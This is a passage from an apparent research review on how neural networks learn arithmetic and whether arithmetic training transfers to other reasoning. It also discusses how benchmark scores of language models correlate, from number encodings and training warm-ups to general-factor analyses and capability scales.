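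BitTokens, their own encoding, gives the network the 64 binary digits that ordinary computers use for decimals. These digits split a number into a fraction part and a power of two. For example, 12 is 1.5 × 2³ and 20 is 1.25 × 2⁴. To multiply them, the network multiplies 1.5 by 1.25 and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁷, or 240. It then produces all the digits of the answer at once.

A small network can multiply numbers with up to 15 significant digits in a single pass if the numbers are suitably encoded and it has enough training. This seriously challenges the idea that multiplication needs written steps. Much of the difficulty for ordinary models must therefore come from their encoding and training.

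Training order mattered as much as the encoding. The team gave the networks easy problems first and moved to harder ones as they improved. Without this ordering, the share of digits the BitTokens network got right before its first error fell from 99% to 39%. Its layers and encoding were the same, so this is further evidence that a network can have the capacity for a method and still not learn it.

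Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small networks, so it isn't clear how far these gains apply to large models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that reversed digits and special labels for each digit's place work well in networks trained from scratch but often can't be added to a large model already trained. In such models, more practice with varied numbers and help while answering, such as written steps, have worked more consistently.

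### Longer numbers and unfamiliar ones

Someone who knows the column method can use it on numbers longer than any they have practised on, but neural networks often can't. Kasliwal's networks, trained on shorter numbers, solved none of the problems with four-digit numbers, even though they wrote out their steps.

Part of the trouble is that a network has to learn which digits belong together from their positions in the text, and a longer number puts digits in positions it hasn't trained on. McLeish and colleagues reported in 2024 that labelling each digit with its place in the number helped a great deal with addition. Their networks, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got up to 99% of 100-digit additions right. Multiplication has been harder to extend to longer numbers. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, earlier methods reached only two or three times the training length.

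The 321-weight network avoids the problem because it applies one rule everywhere and has no positions to learn. Written steps can help a language model in a similar way by breaking a long product into many short lines that look alike however long the numbers are. The leading models of 2026 probably handle twenty-digit products this way, although nobody outside the companies knows how much they were trained on numbers of that size.

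Changing the base is another way to test the method. In base 7, the columns stand for ones, sevens, forty-nines and so on, so 5 × 4 is written 26, meaning two sevens and six. The column method stays the same, but the multiplication table is different. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on problems in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. The models could write up to 10,240 tokens and had 32 attempts at each problem.

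At least one of the 32 answers to every base-10 addition problem was correct. In base-7 multiplication, the models on average never got a correct answer on 40% of the problems. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed on 6% of three-digit problems and 74% of four-digit ones.

These models could write out their steps, so their failures need another explanation. They may have learned multiplication largely as base-10 habits. But people would also struggle in base 7, because few of us know its multiplication table, and a model that converts to base 10 and back uses many of its tokens on the conversion. Results from repeated attempts suggest that different models lacked different things. On six-digit problems, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 got 14% right at the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts, so it apparently had a method but often slipped. The smallest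 version, with 1.5 billion weights, never solved a problem of seven or more digits, which looks much more like a missing method.

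## Whether training on arithmetic improves other reasoning

If arithmetic makes harder reasoning easier to learn, a model trained on more arithmetic should do better on problems that contain no arithmetic. Training people in one skill rarely improves very different skills, but models may differ. The experiment can also be much cleaner with models, because researchers can choose what a model learns from, which they can't do with a child.

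The ideal experiment starts with two identical copies of an untrained network. One learns from ordinary text, and the other learns from the same text with a tenth of it replaced by worked sums. The sums must replace text because adding them would give the second copy more training. Both copies then take tests that involve no calculation, such as logic puzzles or questions about a story. Researchers should repeat the experiment from several random starting points, since two networks can score differently by chance.

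A third copy of the model should train on another exact procedure, such as sorting lists. If sorting helps as much as arithmetic does, the benefit comes from practice at following steps, which arithmetic is only one way to provide.

### Adding sums to small models

An early attempt tested only word problems. In *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks*, Wang and Lu (2023) trained a model built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on artificial multi-step calculations. In each one, the model was given an equation and the values of all but one of its symbols, and had to find the missing value. After further training on word problems, it got 39.8% right on a set called SVAMP, compared with 27.6% for the same model trained without the calculations.

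However, the network only wrote each calculation as a short program, and a Python interpreter did the arithmetic. A version trained to give only the final number did poorly on both the calculations and SVAMP. So the training probably helped by giving the network practice at setting out steps in order, which is also most of what a word problem requires.

Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They trained five small, older models on 1.3 million generated arithmetic problems, with numbers of up to seven digits, before training them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the second stage included about 175,000 worked solutions, all five models benefited from the arithmetic training. The smallest GPT-2 model rose from 14.8% to 19.6% on GSM8K, and from 44.4% to 70.6% on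 an easier set. With only about 7,000 solutions, the two larger GPT-2 models did slightly worse on GSM8K than they did without the arithmetic training.

One of their examples shows that the gain came from better calculation. Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and six more fish sausages than chicken ones, and the task is to find the total. The model planned the solution correctly with or without the extra sums in its training. It worked out 6 + 38 as 42 without them, but got 44 and the right total of 82 after training on them. Gangwar and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment after removing from the training data the sums that appear in the GSM8K test, apart from single-digit ones. The results were similar, so the models had not just memorised the answers they needed.

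In a second experiment, they mixed the sums into GPT-2 Large's general training, which had about a million examples of conversation, programming, mathematics and other tasks. In another version, the sums replaced a tenth of those examples, which kept the total amount of training about equal. The table gives the percentage of word problems each version got right.

| Test | General examples only | Sums added | Sums replacing a tenth |
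|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 30.3 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| ASDiv | 24.5 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| SVAMP | 19.9 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.0 | 16.3 | 12.6 |

Problems in the first three sets need little planning. Wang and Lu counted an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps per problem in the versions they used. On these sets, training on sums helped the model more than training on the general examples they replaced. GSM8K problems usually take more steps, and there the model lost more from missing the general examples than it gained from better arithmetic.

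Training on sums did not help GPT-2 Large outside mathematics. When Gangwar and colleagues added sums to its training, its score on BBH, the set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 19.0% to 18.0%, even though this version had more training in total. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The one-point fall could be chance, and GPT-2 Large is so weak at BBH that a real benefit might not show. Still, this is the most direct test of whether practice at sums improves other reasoning.

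Training on the extra sums made the model less sensitive to changes in a problem's numbers. When Gangwar and colleagues changed the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, using the GSM-Symbolic templates, the model trained without the extra sums lost 44% of its score, while the model trained with them lost 26%. This is further evidence that such drops partly reflect weak arithmetic.

A small network can also learn arithmetic with very little other training. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a network with 86 million weights from scratch on sums worked out in Indonesian, following a method for teaching children. It got more than 80% of new sums right. The new sums resembled those it was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to anything else.

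### Practice without arithmetic

If training on any exact procedure would help, networks should also benefit from exercises without arithmetic. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained networks on tasks such as removing duplicates from a list, closing brackets in the right order, and predicting the next row of a pattern that follows a fixed rule. They then trained the networks on something else.

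One of the tasks the researchers tested was five-digit addition. A tiny two-layer network got 59.1% of the digits right without a warm-up and 69.6% after the pattern exercise, averaged over ten runs. A warm-up on removing duplicates lowered the score to 53.4%. But when the researchers kept only the attention layers from that warm-up and reset the rest of the network, the score rose to 81.1%. The exercise had therefore taught the network some things that helped with addition and others that interfered with it.

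They also shuffled the symbols within the warm-up sequences, which keeps the symbols but destroys the procedure. When they shuffled the best exercise for each task, the benefit disappeared. This shows that the order of the symbols mattered, and not just the extra training. The control is stronger than any in the studies that added sums.

The warm-up also helped larger networks learn from ordinary material. After a few million tokens of such exercises, they needed 55% as much English, 67% as much code and 86% as much school-style mathematics to predict the next token as accurately as networks without it. Surprisingly, the saving was smallest for mathematics, which seems to depend most on exact procedures.

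*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that practice with brackets before training on English helped networks learn it, but practice at repeating a string did not, and too much practice with brackets made the learning worse. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, compared several warm-up exercises for a model with 254 million weights, which then trained on about 100 billion tokens of text. Their own exercise used formal logic, so the model had to write "Q" when given "P implies Q" and "P", for example. They then tested the model on 17 simple tasks, including changing the forms of words and answering questions about a passage.

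| Warm-up | Average score on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Formal logic | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and combining lists | 76.8% |

Sorting exercises made no difference, although sorting is as orderly as logic. The logic exercises may have helped because they resemble language, with statements that refer to one another and symbols that keep their meaning over several lines. The comparison is not quite fair to the model without a warm-up, because the warmed-up models trained on the exercises in addition to the text. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model reached 80%, which could favour those models.

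Lee (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reported that practice at predicting artificial patterns on a grid improved language modelling by up to 6%. In October 2026, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) raised a more serious challenge. The researchers reproduced most of that gain, then changed the random starting values of part of the network. The networks with and without this practice both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed. The practice may therefore have mostly made up for a poor starting point.

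Stern and colleagues also kept the total computation equal. They tried warm-up training on brackets, grid patterns, looking up definitions in artificial lists, and computer code. None of these warm-ups gave better language prediction than spending all the computation on ordinary text, even when text was so scarce that the network had to be trained on it many times. When added to the full text training, brackets and grid patterns helped networks that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The networks also lost their ability to do the exercises once training moved on to text.

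This weakens the general case for warm-ups, though Stern and colleagues did not test formal logic. Jiang and colleagues had tried to rule out the starting-point explanation by shuffling the weights within each layer after the warm-up. Shuffling removed most of the benefit, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their size. But they tested this only with tiny networks on tasks such as addition and sorting.

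None of these studies used arithmetic as preliminary training, so they can't show whether it would have worked better or worse than brackets or logic. They do show that training on some procedures without arithmetic can help, at least when it is added as extra training, and that a network can learn addition more easily after training on something else.

Exercises may improve other reasoning more when a model is rewarded for right answers than when it imitates examples. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposed that models first learn to reason this way on small artificial tasks and move to language later. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested a less ambitious idea by rewarding an existing model for solving artificial logic problems. The model's average score on ordinary tests started at 49.4% and rose by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points after about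 100 training steps, with larger gains from richer forms of logic. Training on written solutions did not reproduce the gains, and neither did giving rewards regardless of whether the answer was right.

### Training on mathematics as a whole

Training on mathematics as a whole might improve reasoning even if training on arithmetic, a small part of it, does not. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of training: reading large amounts of mathematical text, answering questions about science and mathematics, copying short solutions, copying long solutions that include checks of the work, and being rewarded for right answers.

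They tested the first three training methods on eight sets of questions about logic, science and common sense. Of two models trained on mathematical text, one improved on six sets and the other on four. The model trained on science and maths questions improved on four and got worse on three. Two models trained to reproduce short solutions each improved on two sets and got worse on six, although their school maths scores rose sharply. All five got worse at WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

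Many of these changes were only a point or two, so the exact counts mean little. But the models trained on a broad range of mathematical text did better than those trained only on maths problems, perhaps because mathematical text covers many other subjects.

Training on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO, a model that Zhou and colleagues tested but did not train, learned from only 817 maths problems with long solutions. It scored 44.5% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, compared with 26.4% for the model it started from, and it improved on the other five tests outside mathematics. Its answers also became much longer on every kind of question. On another logic test, the average length grew from 414 tokens to 2,303.

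A model can't learn much new mathematics from 817 problems, so this one probably learned to write out and check its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea with a similar model, s1.1, by training a version on the same questions with shortened solutions. The version trained on long solutions scored 37.0% on ZebraLogic, and the one trained on short solutions scored 21.1%, lower than before any of this training. The mathematics can't explain the difference, because the questions were the same.

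Longer answers don't explain all of the improvement. A model with 32 billion weights, trained with rewards for right answers to maths problems, improved from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA, a test of logic, while its answers stayed about the same length. It also improved at programming and school science, but not at GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A smaller model with the same kind of training improved on GPQA and hardly changed on the other three. If the training had taught one general skill, both models would probably have improved on the same tests.

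Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared copying and rewards more directly. They took one model, Qwen3-14B, and trained it on a single set of maths problems in different ways. One version copied long solutions from a larger model, and another got rewards for right answers. Both became far better at mathematics, going from 60.4% to 85.0% and 87.8% on one standard test. These are their scores on everything else:

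| Test | Before | Copied long solutions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
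| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The version trained with rewards improved on all eight tests, while the version trained to copy solutions got worse on six. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's internal activations and choice of words much more than rewards did. On maths problems, the words whose likelihood changed most under rewards included "But" and "So", which connect steps in an argument. Copying also affected many words unrelated to the problem. A model can therefore learn the same mathematics and keep or lose its other abilities, depending on how it was trained.

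Some of the changes look too large to be changes in reasoning. The version that scored 2.3% on spotting invented facts was probably not answering in the expected form, since guessing should score far higher. The rise from 10.7% in planning may have come from learning the expected form, since the original model had no training in how to answer questions.

The study also lacks the third copy from the ideal experiment, the same model given the same rewards for problems without mathematics. The gains could therefore come from learning to check answers on any subject. The gains from artificial logic in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* make this explanation more likely. Mathematics may be useful for such training mainly because a computer can mark the answers.

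### From language to numbers

Training on language might improve mathematics more than training on mathematics improves other skills. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that several models became better at GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, after training to sort texts into categories. They improved less on a test of plain arithmetic, so they had probably become better at reading the problems. In the same study, training on programming raised a maths score by 9.4, while training on maths lowered the programming score by about 1.

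Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, asked whether training on language first helps a network learn a new number. They removed digits and mathematical symbols from a large collection of web text, except in common dates and times, and trained a network the size of GPT-2 on what was left. They then trained it on sums of up to four single digits, such as 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4. Zero never appeared as a number in its own right, though the digit could end an answer such as 10. They trained a second network of the same size on the same sums, without the earlier training on text.

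Neither network could then solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, and neither could two larger models with about a billion weights each. When the researchers mixed in some examples with zero, both of the original networks learned, but the one trained on English needed 48.5% fewer of them on average over five runs. With 64 such examples among 10,000 sums, the English-trained network solved more than 60% of the problems with zero.

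Here a general ability made an elementary one easier to learn, whereas the prerequisite view emphasises the reverse. But the English text still referred to numbers and quantities. Zeng and colleagues had turned digits into words to avoid discarding too much text, so the network could still have read about "one hundred percent" or having nothing left. They also did not test a network that had first learned brackets or code. Given the warm-up results, some other kind of practice might have helped with zero just as much.

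### Learning a part from the whole

A network trained only on a harder task may also learn the arithmetic that task requires. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built an artificial game for checking exactly how much of that arithmetic a network has learned.

Each round of the game has a board with five slots. Four weights, each of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 units, go into slots one at a time. The simple part of the task is to add up the weights in each slot.

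The harder part uses only the first slot. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything else is "middle". The game also has a hidden switch, which starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a middle board leaves it alone. The switch sets the probabilities for the next board:

| Switch | Next board low | Next board middle | Next board high |
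|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose the first board has 8, 9 and 9 in the first slot. The total is 26, so the board is high and the switch turns on. The second board has 2, 3, 4 and 4 in that slot, which total 13, so it is a middle board and the switch stays on. The third board is then high with probability 1/2. If the first board had been low, that probability would be 1/4, even with the same second board. A network therefore has to combine the current total with what happened earlier.

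Tsiokos trained small networks to predict the next category from the individual weights, without specifying that they should add or that only the first slot mattered. On average, their predictions were almost perfect. A simple probe could read the first slot's total from the networks' activations on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which the task never uses, the figure fell to between 5% and 10%. In a version of the game that used all five slots, all five totals became easy to read.

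So the networks learned the part of the arithmetic that the task needed, but not perfectly. In a later version of the experiment, three networks treated 473 boards between them as if they belonged to the wrong category, out of 24,435 possible boards for each network. In 433 of those cases, the total was within one unit of 12 or 24, where a small error in adding changes the category. The original networks also failed on some unusual histories. Their worst errors were about 0.25, which is what a network gets if it has the switch in the wrong position:

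$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right| + \left|\tfrac14-\tfrac14\right| + \left|\tfrac14-\tfrac12\right|\right) = \tfrac14$$

Tsiokos calls this combination of low average error and failures on particular inputs "jagged competence". Bad arithmetic doesn't account for all of the failures, some of which remain unexplained.

The study also includes a small version of the ideal experiment. Some networks trained on the totals as well as the predictions, which should have helped if practice at sums improves the harder task. These networks misread 473 to 815 boards each, while those trained on prediction alone misread 58 to 328. The networks trained on both had learned to add fairly well, but nothing made them use the totals when predicting. When Tsiokos connected the learned totals to the part that makes the prediction, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 2.8 to 17.

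Each network misread at most two boards when it received exact totals from outside, as if from a calculator, with a separate input for each possible value. When the same totals came as plain numbers, the three networks misread 317, 121 and 10 boards.

The ability to add was also easy to lose. Tsiokos took a network that added perfectly and continued training it on prediction alone. In three runs, after a single update, the network was right on only 393, 5 and 518 of the 1,555 possible sequences of weights. An AI company that teaches a model arithmetic early can't assume the skill will survive later training.

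These networks had only about 40,000 weights, and the game is far simpler than language. Still, they learned a harder task without learning its arithmetic first, and they did the task better when they had accurate arithmetic and could use it. If language models learn in the same way, they should be good at the sums that are useful for their training text and unreliable at others, much as the market children were good at the sums in their sales and unreliable at school exercises.

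### Taking arithmetic out of training

Adding arithmetic to a model's training data can show that arithmetic helps with other reasoning, but not that a model needs it, because every ordinary language model has already been trained on a great deal of arithmetic. To test whether a model needs arithmetic to learn to reason, researchers would have to train one on data with the arithmetic removed.

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, ran a similar small-scale experiment at Meta. While developing models with fewer than a billion weights, they left out one collection of training text at a time and measured how well the resulting model predicted selected passages of code, mathematics and general knowledge. The mathematical collections helped mainly with mathematics. General web pages helped most in all three areas, and code helped mathematics more than a large collection of mathematical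 web pages helped code.

These results don't suggest that mathematics is a foundation for everything else. But each model's training data left out only one collection, so it still included other mathematical text and all the sums in ordinary web pages. Predicting a passage is also an easier test than solving a problem.

A decisive experiment would train a model large enough to reason well, with arithmetic removed from all its text and any later training. Removing it would be difficult because prices, recipes, sports results and computer programs all contain sums. Zeng and colleagues kept only 45% of their documents after filtering out digits and symbols, and the text still contained numbers written as words. The filtering would also remove careful explanations of other things, so the comparison model should lose an equal amount of similar text without sums. Researchers would then have to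 check that the filtered model could not add.

If that model did as well as the comparison model on problems without calculation, the prerequisite view would be wrong about learning. If it did worse, researchers could train another copy with sorting or formal logic in place of the missing sums. If this copy matched the comparison model, that would mean the first model had needed practice at exact procedures, and that arithmetic was only one source of it. If only restoring the sums produced a match, that would be the best evidence so far that arithmetic itself matters.

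## Whether scores on simple and hard tasks rise together

In experiments so far, training models on arithmetic has done little to improve their other reasoning. Arithmetic could still be a useful test. If the models that are best at long multiplication are nearly always the best at proofs and programming too, testers can use multiplication scores to rank models on all three, whether or not one skill helps the other. Psychologists have studied this kind of correlation between skills in people for more than a century.

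### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even unrelated ones. He proposed that a single general ability, called *g*, explained this. A general factor gives each person one number, chosen to account for as much of the difference in scores across all the tests as possible.

To extract one, a researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. The researcher puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the simplest method, each person's general score is then a weighted sum,

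$$G_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

where $z_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$. The researcher picks the weights $w_j$ that make $G$ vary as much as possible from person to person. This $G$ is the first principal component, and the share of the variation it captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, and $r$ isn't negative, the share is

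$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated tests give 20%, which is no more than one test's worth. Five tests that all correlate at 0.71 give 77%.

In people, a general factor called *g* usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The factor shows that scores rise together, but psychologists still disagree about why. Spearman thought *g* was a real mental capacity. Others, starting with Thomson in 1916, have argued that the same correlations appear if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests happen to share some of them.

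### One number for a language model

With language models, each row of the table is a model instead of a person. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, did an early analysis of this kind on 1,232 models from a public leaderboard, using 22 tests on subjects from medicine to world history. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten tests at random, extracted a factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average, so the choice among these tests hardly affected the factor.

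A leaderboard can contain many slightly altered copies of the same model, which may inflate the correlations. Ilić and Gilles Gignac repeated the analysis in 2024 after removing 3,271 of 3,862 models as too similar to others. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. The test most closely tied to it was a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. Scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, predicted scores on health questions (a correlation of 0.75) almost as well as they predicted scores on that maths test (0.80).

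In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that models' abilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation: understanding a text, predicting ordinary text, and reasoning. GSM8K and puzzles about abstract patterns were clearly associated with the reasoning factor, but two tests of deduction were only weakly associated with it. The team acknowledges that the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, and 29 models are very few for 27 tasks.

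This disagrees with Ilić less than it seems to. Correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, which is compatible with a broader factor above them. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, which is harder to reconcile with a single ability.

A few dimensions may be enough to summarise models' scores for most purposes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. The first component, which reflected general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave most weight to maths and programming, and the third to programming. The team used the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict closely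 how well the much stronger GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks with many steps. Programming ability mattered most for that prediction, so the general component alone would not have been enough.

More recent figures are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests. In most of these studies, the closest thing to an arithmetic test is a set of word problems, so the results are better evidence of whether skill at school maths goes with other abilities than of whether skill at bare sums does.

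### How size makes unrelated skills rise together

Suppose that knowing capital cities and doing long multiplication have nothing to do with each other, but that both improve as models get bigger. Five invented models might score like this:

| Weights (billions) | Capitals (%) | Multiplication (%) | Capitals, compared with trend | Multiplication, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | +4 | −2 |
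| 3 | 33 | 34 | −2 | +4 |
| 10 | 46 | 50 | −4 | 0 |
| 30 | 63 | 66 | −2 | −4 |
| 100 | 84 | 92 | +4 | +2 |

The trend adds 15 points for capitals and 20 for multiplication with each step up in size. Across the five models, the two scores correlate at 0.98, and a single component accounts for 99% of the variation. The last two columns, however, have a correlation of exactly zero, so a model that knows more capitals than its size would suggest is no more likely to be good at multiplication. Someone who saw only the scores could easily miss this and conclude that the models had a strong general ability.

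Real models do improve with scale in this way. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose in step with the logarithm of the computation used in training, which explained over 90% of the component's variation. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. Human testing doesn't have this problem, because people don't differ in size by a factor of a hundred, as models can. When the thesis fits a different statistical model, in which size contributes to several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappears.

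The number of weights correlated with Ilić's general factor at only 0.48, so it can't be the whole explanation. But it is a crude measure of scale, because a large model may have had little training or been built with an older, less efficient method.

Krakauer instead removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of the five tests over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. All ten pairs of tests still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component still explained 77% of the variation. A model that scored above the trend on one test therefore tended to do so on the others. This is better evidence of something general than the original 90%, although it doesn't fully remove the effect of model size, since a company can release a large model and a small one on the same day.

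The weakest of the ten correlations, 0.47, was between GSM8K and GPQA, the set of hard science questions. This pair comes closest to comparing simple calculation with difficult reasoning. GSM8K correlated much more strongly with HumanEval, a programming test (0.90).

In a separate analysis, Krakauer subtracted the first component itself to remove differences in the models' overall level. GSM8K and GPQA then correlated at −0.80, so a model that did better on one than its overall level predicted tended to do worse than predicted on the other. Most pairs of tests were now negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24.

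The average correlation between the leftover scores means very little, because the subtraction itself produces it. If five tests have equal weight, each model's five leftover scores must add up to zero, so a model above its own level on one test must be below it on another. The average correlation then has to be about $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, whatever the tests measure. Only the differences between pairs of tests are informative. Leftover scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlated positively with those on GPQA (0.59), and those on GSM8K with those on HumanEval (0.53).

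Even this grouping may only reflect how hard the tests are. Recent models' scores bunch up near the top on GSM8K, while weak models do little better than guess on GPQA. As models improve, their scores rise first on the easy test and later on the hard one, so the two tests can seem to measure different abilities when they measure the same one at different levels. The grouping also rests on only 19 models and on the tenth of the variation that the first component didn't explain.

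Removing the overall level can also remove too much. If bigger models are better at both multiplication and proof because they are better at reasoning, subtracting the effect of size subtracts the effect of reasoning too. Comparing models that are about equally strong but were trained differently avoids some of this problem. If one of them is better at arithmetic and no better at anything else, its size can't explain the lack of a connection.

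### Better at sums, not always better with numbers

Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, tested 49 models on the basic number skills of arithmetic, comparison and normalisation. Each question gives two statements, and the model has to decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. In one arithmetic question, the first statement is that Sam has 9 dimes and gets 7 more, and the second is that Sam now has 16. A comparison question might be about whether Willy, with 1,400 crayons, has more than Lucy, with 290. Normalisation is recognising the same number in another form, such as 16 and sixteen, or 40 millimetres and 4 centimetres.

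Mahendra and colleagues conclude that training in mathematics doesn't generally improve number skills beyond arithmetic. Their results include several pairs of models, each with a general model and a maths model from the same developer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of these pairs, with the general model first. All the models in it have about seven billion weights.

| Task | DeepSeek | InternLM2 | Qwen2.5 |
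|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 48.1 → 56.7 | 49.4 → 49.8 | 55.5 → 61.9 |
| Comparison using "more than" or "less than" | 47.2 → 38.1 | 54.2 → 49.5 | 57.6 → 63.1 |
| Comparison of two stated quantities | 56.1 → 53.5 | 65.5 → 50.2 | 72.2 → 72.9 |
| Digits and number words | 96.2 → 92.2 | 94.5 → 75.4 | 93.0 → 96.5 |
| Units of measurement | 78.3 → 79.7 | 87.6 → 68.9 | 83.1 → 85.1 |

The DeepSeek pair fits the conclusion best. Its maths model was almost nine points better at arithmetic and nine points worse at the first kind of comparison. InternLM2's maths model was barely better at arithmetic and far worse at most of the other tasks. But Qwen's maths model was better at all five tasks, so specialising in maths doesn't have to weaken a model's other number skills.

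All the arithmetic scores are low, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Always answering "true" would have scored 42%. Many of the maths models also hardly ever answered that a statement was open, perhaps because nearly every problem in maths training has an answer. This habit would lower their scores on the first kind of comparison, where about a quarter of the statements are open, even if they knew which number was larger. It can't explain InternLM2's lower scores on number words and units, where every statement is either true or false.

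Familiarity with the format mattered too. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller and older model, got only 45.1% in arithmetic but 79.5% in comparing two stated quantities, more than any model in the table. It had already been trained on questions whose answers were true, false or open. The pairs are therefore good evidence that small models' scores on arithmetic and comparison can diverge, but they don't show how much the underlying abilities differ.

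### Uneven abilities, similar in every system

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compared each system's abilities with one another. They had two AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 test questions demands of various abilities, and they sorted these abilities into eight groups. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand it could usually meet. They liken this to knowing how high an athlete can jump rather than what percentage of jumps the athlete has cleared.

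The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had very similar profiles. On a logarithmic scale, their average level was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 4.02 for language, but only 1.99 for planning actions and 0.29 for object permanence, which is knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight. The systems differed much less from one another, with overall averages ranging from about 2.6 to 3.7.

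This is consistent with a general factor, because a general factor only describes how models differ from one another. Suppose every system is strong on facts and weak on objects, and the better systems are somewhat better at both. A factor analysis will find one dominant factor, even though no system is good at everything. A buyer could then use a test of facts to pick the system that tracks objects best, and still badly overestimate how well it tracks them.

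The systems differed most in planning actions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37. They differed relatively little in knowledge and language, so a test of facts would not have shown this gap.

The shape of these profiles may partly come from the rating scales. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 on one ability is as hard as a demand of 4 on another. If the ratings understate how hard the questions about objects are, every system will look weak in that area. Testing people on the same questions would help settle this, but the team has not yet done so.

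### What a narrow score predicts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the idea of a single number to practical use. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They then gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, so that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

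A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The original GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, the leading model at the time of the analysis, had 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

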